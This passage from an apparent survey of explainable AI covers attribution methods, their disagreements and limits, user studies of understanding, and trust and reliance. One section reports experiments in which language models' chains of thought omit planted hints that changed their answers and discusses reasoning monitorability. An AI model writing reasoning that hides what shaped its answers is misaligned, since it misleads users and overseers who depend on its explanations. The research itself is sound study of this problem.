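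Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of its own model and took the large changes in the maps as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also give different maps for different weights. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly.

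### When explanation methods disagree

If nobody knows the correct explanation, another option is to run several methods on the same case and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. They counted methods as disagreeing if they chose different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

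Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

FeatureAgreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose LIME ranks missed payments, debts and income highest, in that order, and SHAP ranks missed payments, time in the job and debts highest. They share two of three features, so their agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both lists. Only missed payments does, so the agreement on this measure is 1/3.

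They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photos, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used the same large regions (rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement generally seemed to increase with more features and more complex models.

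In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP was the usual choice for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and would have hidden the asthma rule. Of the 14 participants who had encountered this problem in their own work, only about two mentioned trying to measure faithfulness.

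However, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a credit score rises with debts up to $20,000 and then stays level, and the applicant owes $40,000. The gradient for debts is zero, because owing slightly less would not change the score. SHAP gives debts a large positive number, because the score is higher than it would be with typical debts. Both results are true of the model. Bove and colleagues make the same point about LIME and SHAP, which rest on different assumptions and can differ even if both are faithful.

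A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. LIME generates its altered cases at random, so two runs on the same applicant may give different lists. Similar applicants may get different explanations too, but Bove and colleagues note that the model can be the cause. If the model treats two similar people very differently, a faithful explanation has to reflect that.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would make the explanations less confusing for the lender, but methods that agree can all be wrong.

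### What attributions cannot tell us

In the debt example, SHAP's number was correct, but an officer who took it as advice might tell the applicant to pay off $1,000, which would achieve nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, an input's number depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

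The problem is easiest to see in a model with one input. Suppose a credit model uses only income, the applicant's score is 45, and the average is 40. A complete method must give income +5, because income is the only input. It gives +5 whether a slightly higher income would raise the score or lower it. With more inputs, the proof similarly leaves the model unchanged near the applicant and changes it further away until the attribution has any value we choose.

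More formally, a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, such as "a higher income would raise the score" and "a higher income would lower it", by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem states that

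specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule for reading the attribution can beat that trade-off.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the input varies continuously, that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and that the possible models are flexible enough to bend outside that range, as ordinary neural networks are. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it does not show that SHAP misleads people about the particular network a lender has trained.

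Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at more typical cases. In one family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, one of them on credit approvals. They tested how well attributions showed whether the output was sensitive to an input, and whether raising or lowering that input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, although the features were single pixels, which few users would ask about.

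Attributions reveal how a linear model behaves, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For other questions, the user can run the model many times. If there is a limit on how quickly the output can change as the input changes, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an X-ray diagnosis, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a question about one applicant's debts needs only a few runs.

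If an applicant asks whether smaller debts would have helped, the lender should run the model with smaller debts. SHAP measures something else, and mistaking its values for the result of such a test can have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### Language models that explain themselves

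A language model can explain its answers in words, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning as it generates any other text, and it is not guaranteed to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like one.

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning gave other reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1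 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this experiment to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

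This left 10,276 cases. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge them. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model made little difference. Young also judged the same cases with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models if the search found nothing. The two methods gave quite different results:

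| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

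The second row shows how much the result depends on the definition of acknowledgement. A chain of thought may mention the professor and then describe the answer as reached independently. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

We should be careful about comparing studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model may have changed. The model may also have switched to the hinted option by coincidence in some cases, and it would then be correct not to mention the hint.

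People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers might also omit it because they are short.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged the hint in 51% of these wrong-hint cases, but ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did.

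Afolabi and colleagues also adapted the deletion test. For each step of a model's explanation, they blacked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They conclude that the answer often did not depend on the stated steps. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment provides, because an exam question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor might also give the same answer with one of them missing.

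Signals inside a model can reveal more than its text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that reader.

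*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) likewise found that tracking a model's internal activity as it reasoned detected unfaithful reasoning better than reading the visible text alone. But these methods need access to the inside of the model, which customers of a commercial model do not have. Written reasoning also matters for oversight, since one AI agent often monitors another by reviewing its reasoning and actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

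### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Leaving something out is not enough reason to reject an explanation. Scientists often use idealised models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well. An explanation of a neural network could be useful in the same way if it captured the main pattern and ignored the rest.

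Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide some evidence for this. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The benefit is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

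gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the self-explanations seem to contain some information that the other models lack.

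These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a chain of thought can describe a model's usual criteria fairly well and still omit an unusual influence. However, the predictors were language models, and people may not benefit as much.

The comparison with science also has limits. Engineers know that the ideal gas law fails near the point where a gas turns into a liquid, but the reader of an explanation usually doesn't know when the explanation will fail. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were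 swapped, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the principle.

What an explanation can leave out also depends on its purpose. A loan officer who wants a rough idea of how the model scores people can do without the rare exceptions. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs the factors that decided their case, even if they are exceptional. A developer looking for faults often needs the oddities that a simplified explanation would omit. In the hint experiments, apart from coincidences, the missing factor was the one that had changed the answer, so leaving it out cannot be defended as a harmless simplification.

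## Understanding as an aim and how it is measured

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave a loan officer with a wrong idea of it. The officer might misread a number, or assume that the reasons for one refusal apply to every applicant. Researchers therefore have to test what people understand as well as whether the explanation is faithful, and they first have to decide what someone who understands a model should be able to do.

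### What it takes to understand a model

Researchers usually describe understanding in terms of the person's mental model of the system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a functional mental model as one that corresponds closely to what the system can actually do. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers test what it enables the person to do:

- predict the model's output for a new case,
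- predict how the output would change if the input changed,
- notice when the model is wrong.

The first two abilities, together called simulatability, don't guarantee the third. With the points table described earlier, a loan officer can predict every score by adding up the points. But the table leaves out savings, so an applicant with 55 points would be refused even with enough in the bank to repay the loan ten times over. To notice this mistake, the officer has to know something about lending that isn't in the table. Conversely, an experienced officer might recognise an absurd score from a neural network without being able to predict any of its scores.

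### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after they had to explain how a device or natural phenomenon works. They called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal systems than for facts or procedures. One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. It is also harder to tell what a complete explanation would contain than to tell whether one knows the capital of a country.

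*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a credit model produce the same illusion. Participants imagined lending money through an online platform. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests, with each input shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value. Participants could also load other requests or invent their own and see the predictions.

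The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that people thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. In six of the eight test questions, they chose the range the model's prediction would fall in, and in the other two they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest predicted risk. They answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, while random guessing would have given 1.86.

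Another 40 people did the study with a moderator present. They spent much longer on it but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. Their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write down how the model works, whereas the online participants stayed confident until they saw their results.

Some of the final drop may be due to disappointment at a low score on a hard test. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so we don't know how much they improved people's scores, if at all. The explanations did make people feel that they understood the model better, but most of them could not then predict what it would do. Shapley values may encourage this overconfidence because they hide interactions between inputs, which makes it tempting to generalise from a few applicants.

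### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and a real task. The lender could have loan officers assess applications with and without explanations and count how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the program's explanations with ones written by people. Application-grounded evaluation gives the best evidence that an explanation helps with that task, but it is slow and expensive, and the result may not apply to other tasks.

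Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say how the input would have to change to alter that output. Such experiments are cheaper and easier to control, so they are good for general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. However, they cannot show that an explanation will help a loan officer make better decisions.

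Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable property that is supposed to make a model easier to understand, such as a small number of rules, and check whether a method achieves it. This is reasonable for a method at an early stage, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. But the result is evidence about understanding only if experiments with people have already shown that the property matters. The deletion and scrambling tests in the previous section don't involve people either, but they measure faithfulness rather than understanding.

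Results from an evaluation at one level can be misleading about another. In the DARPA study of collapsed lungs, radiologists became good at predicting the algorithm, which would count as success in a simplified task. An evaluation on the real task would have measured whether they diagnosed patients better.

### Guessing apartment prices

Two of the most popular properties of interpretable models are a small number of inputs and visible workings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

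Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some people the model used all eight, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Only some participants could see the model's weights. The researchers chose the apartments and rounded the predictions so that all participants saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

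The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then went through these steps for each of twelve new ones:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction.
3. Estimate the actual price.

The simulation error is the difference between the guess in step 1 and the model's prediction. It was smallest for people who saw a model with two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. They could have calculated their answers from the weights on the screen, but a pilot study suggests that they also learned the weights. In the pilot, people who had seen these weights gave estimates closer to the model's prediction even before they saw that prediction. People who saw all eight weights made larger errors than any other group, including those who saw no weights.

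More surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its errors less than people who could not. The error was in the prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which was far too high because the model added more than a million dollars for the bathrooms alone. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided all prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States, had the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction.

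Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made no significant difference for people who got the warning, but among the rest, those who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't.

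These results are consistent with the idea that people were distracted. On ordinary apartments, people followed the small, visible model no more closely than the large, hidden one, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that people trust a model more if they can see how it works.

The researchers knew that extra bathrooms would mislead the model because they had read its weights. Readable weights therefore helped people who were looking for faults and had time to do so, and the results do not show that hiding the weights is better. The participants were lay people paid between $1 and $2.50, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms whether or not the weights were visible.

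### Which explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether post-hoc explanations improve simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. Earlier experiments had often made the output too easy to predict. LIME, for example, shows the model's predicted probability, so people who see the explanation of a case can read off the model's prediction. If the model is usually right, people can also do well without understanding it, by solving the task themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases whose explanations they had not seen, and chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

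They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They went back to the same examples, now with explanations, and predicted the new cases again.
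- In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case with the network's output and predicted the output for an altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output.

Any improvement in the second round should be due to the explanations, although practice might also have helped.

Besides LIME, the experiment included Anchor, which gives a condition under which the output would very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary alters the input step by step until the output changes. Prototype is a network that classifies a case by finding the most similar example in a learned set, and it shows that example to the user. Composite combines all four. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with statistically significant results in bold. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

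| Method | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are significant. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one even if no method worked, so the evidence for LIME and Prototype is weak. But the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

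An explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output when the input changes. The network classified a sentence from a film review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's explanation did not help predict the new output, because it covered only sentences that contain "bittersweet". The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses, across all methods, predicted this.

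Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but the study found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the output correctly.

### When language models explain themselves

The same tests can be used on explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

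The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. They did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers now use other language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth also tried this, and explanations improved a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 30, far more than they helped people. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so the models were poor substitutes for people.

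In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found another problem when they asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without seeing any examples or explanations, apparently because they tend to make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. One explanation indicated that words about teeth and dentistry counted towards the class "dentist", and another that words about scholarship and professors counted against it. In tests on dentists, physicians and surgeons, the methods that produced these two explanations had the same average score.

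One remedy is to hide the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". But then a useless explanation can do very well. Poché and colleagues tested one that only revealed which class was which, and it beat every real method. They recommend always including such an explanation for comparison and testing more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

Results also depend on what the model is explaining. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped other language models predict yes-or-no judgements (see the previous section). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations by two Qwen models did not help with predicting unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Further training made the explanations more specific and confident, but often wrong. After this training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

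Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal. In one of its projects, language models checked factual claims and explained their uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The explanations were more faithful when the researchers increased the model's attention to the relevant passages, but people rated them as more helpful when the researchers only mentioned those passages in the prompt.

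The thesis also includes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or no explanation, and everyone could open two passages of evidence. People found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful but relied mainly on the evidence, and 64% opened both passages for every claim. This makes sense if they mostly wanted to know whether the claim was true, since they could find that out from the evidence without understanding the model.

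### Why results are hard to compare

We cannot average these experiments to find out how much explanations help. One measured errors in dollars, another counted correct answers out of eight, and others reported percentages. The participants included online workers, students who knew some statistics, and volunteers. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, found that only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 user studies and sorted their measures of explainability into six groups. Since researchers also disagree about terms, two studies that report better "understanding" may have measured different things.

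Even similar tests can give different results. In Hong and Roth's experiment, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. If people already get 82% right, an explanation can raise their accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which differences appeared when people had to manipulate the inputs but not in forward simulation. It also reports that studies disagree about whether people do better on tests of understanding with readable models or with black boxes.

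Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measure of success in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns, such as methods that work well whenever users have little time. But each cell would need its own experiment with suitable users, and all the experiments in a row would have to use the same measure of success.

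### Asking people whether they understand

Asking people to rate their own understanding is useful even though they often misjudge it. Ratings are easy to collect, and a lender can gather them from loan officers during normal work, when a test would be disruptive. The officers' impressions also matter in themselves, since an officer who finds the explanations baffling may stop reading them. If researchers also ask for reasons, they can learn why an explanation failed, as Hong and Roth did.

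Ratings can also reflect real understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easier if they had correctly understood the information in them. But these easier explanations were also the ones that led people to wrong conclusions about matters the explanations did not cover. This is a serious weakness because every simplified explanation leaves something out.

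People can also underestimate how well they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* cites a study in which explanations of readable models improved people's tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood.

Ratings are therefore poor evidence that one explanation teaches people more than another, so researchers who want to know have to test people's understanding. They can still collect ratings alongside the test, preferably both before and after people see their results. The difference between the two ratings would help the lender identify loan officers who are confident but mistaken, and so don't know to ask for help.

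## Trust and calibrated reliance

A loan officer who understands a model fairly well must still decide, for each application, whether to follow its score or override it. The aim is calibrated reliance, but researchers have often studied instead whether explanations make people trust a system. Trust is easier to measure because researchers can ask people about it, but an increase in trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

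### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as believing that a model will do a particular thing, which the paper calls a contract, and accepting being worse off if it does not. A loan officer might trust a model to predict defaults accurately but not to treat men and women alike, so asking whether the officer trusts the model makes little sense unless we specify what the model is trusted to do.

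The definition also requires a perceived risk for there to be trust. An officer who already knows the answer is not trusting the model by agreeing with it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore object to experiments that ask people whether they trust a system on a trivial task, where they do not depend on it and lose nothing if it fails.

A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the user would still trust the model if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted. Because a user may have an appropriate amount of trust for a bad reason, *A Systematic Review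 on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust.

Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from this definition. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse (or replace it with a perfect one), and measure again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Trust based on some explanations would probably fail this test. For example, Guided Backpropagation produces pictures that hardly depend on what a network has learned, so a doctor who trusted the network because of them would have the same reason to trust it after researchers had made it worse.

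People can have good reasons for trust without any explanation. A long record of correct diagnoses is a good reason to trust a doctor, and good results in tests on cases like those it will be used for are a good reason to trust a model. An explanation offers a different reason, that the model's reasoning looks sound. For this to work, the user has to understand the reasoning and know what sound reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree about a rare disease and still have no grounds for trusting it.

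### Why more trust can be a failure

Since an explanation can succeed by lowering trust, Jacovi and colleagues count greater distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of XAI.

They also argue that trust in a model's correctness depends more on being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones than on its average accuracy. Suppose a credit model is right about half of all applications, no better than tossing a coin. An explanation then shows that it is almost always right about employees and almost always wrong about the self-employed. The model has not improved, but the officer can now use it for employees and ignore it, or even do the opposite of what it recommends, for the self-employed.

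Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, tested the common assumption that explanations increase trust. They combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mainly about systems other than generative AI. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They describe this as moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section. "Weak" seems fairer, because differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

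The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. If the estimate of that variation is right, the true correlation in another study could easily be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, so part of the correlation may come from people who like a system and so rate it as both clear and trustworthy.

A bigger problem is that the average does not distinguish systems that deserved trust from those that did not. An explanation that reduced people's trust by exposing a faulty model would lower the correlation, even though it had worked as intended. Atf and Lewis recognize this danger and distinguish enforcing trust, by showing people selected information that makes a system look good, from giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. Either approach could produce a correlation between explainability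 and trust.

### From what people feel to what they do

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that we may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best we can get, or trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

People's stated willingness to rely on an AI system is related to how often they follow its advice, but not closely enough for one to substitute for the other. In an experiment in Sun's thesis, the two had a correlation of 0.43, so stated willingness accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Stated willingness tended to be higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

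Researchers therefore have to observe what people do with right and wrong advice. A common method is to count how much of the right advice they follow and how much of the wrong advice they reject. But if the officer would have approved an applicant anyway and the model also recommends approval, the officer's decision does not tell us anything about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then look only at cases in which the person and the model disagreed at first and one of them was right, and calculate two ratios:

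relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong at first, got right advice and adopted it) / (all cases where the person was wrong at first and got right advice)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right at first, got wrong advice and resisted it) / (all cases where the person was right at first and got wrong advice)

Both would be 100% for someone with perfectly calibrated reliance. A low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and a low relative self-reliance means overreliance.

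Suppose a loan officer assesses 100 applications, first alone and then with the model's advice. The officer alone gets 65 right and the model alone gets 85. When they agree, the officer keeps the original answer. The table shows how many final decisions are right, depending on whether the officer's original answer and the model's advice were right.

| Right at first | Applications | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
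|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and model | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the model | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 82 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 70% (21/30) to 80% (24/30), while relative self-reliance falls from 40% (4/10) to 30% (3/10). So the officer makes more correct decisions but catches fewer of the model's mistakes.

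The explanations in this example have made the officer ten percentage points more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong, so they have not helped the officer to tell the two apart. Accuracy rises only because the model is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If the model had been right in 10 and the officer in 30, the same change would have lost two correct decisions instead of gaining two.

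The officer and the model together also do worse than the model alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the pair performs better than both the person alone and the model alone. To get more than 85 right, the officer would have to decide at least 31 of the 40 disagreements correctly, but manages only 25 without explanations and 27 with them. An officer who adopted right advice 24 times would have to reject seven of the ten pieces of wrong advice to reach 31.

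If the officer cannot tell when the model is wrong, the most accurate policy is to always follow it. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that follow no pattern a person could notice. But an officer who always followed the model would never catch a mistake, so there would be little point in having an officer. A lender that employs the officer as a safeguard may care more about the uncaught mistake than about the two extra correct decisions.

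### Experiments up to 2024

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an influential experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The model's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

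Schemmer and colleagues used their two ratios in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the model was right about half of them. One group saw only the model's answer, while the other also saw the words that LIME identified as important. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

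Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people agree with the model more often, since simply agreeing more often would also have lowered their resistance to wrong advice. The experiment was too small to establish this. Each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so resistance to wrong advice could have fallen by as much as adoption of right advice rose. Even with explanations, people were not significantly more accurate than they had been alone.

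Trust ratings averaged 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale. Explanations led people to adopt correct advice more often but not to report more trust, so a study that used only a questionnaire would have found no effect.

Explanations that include example cases involve a clearer trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people followed correct advice more often with these explanations than with ones that only showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

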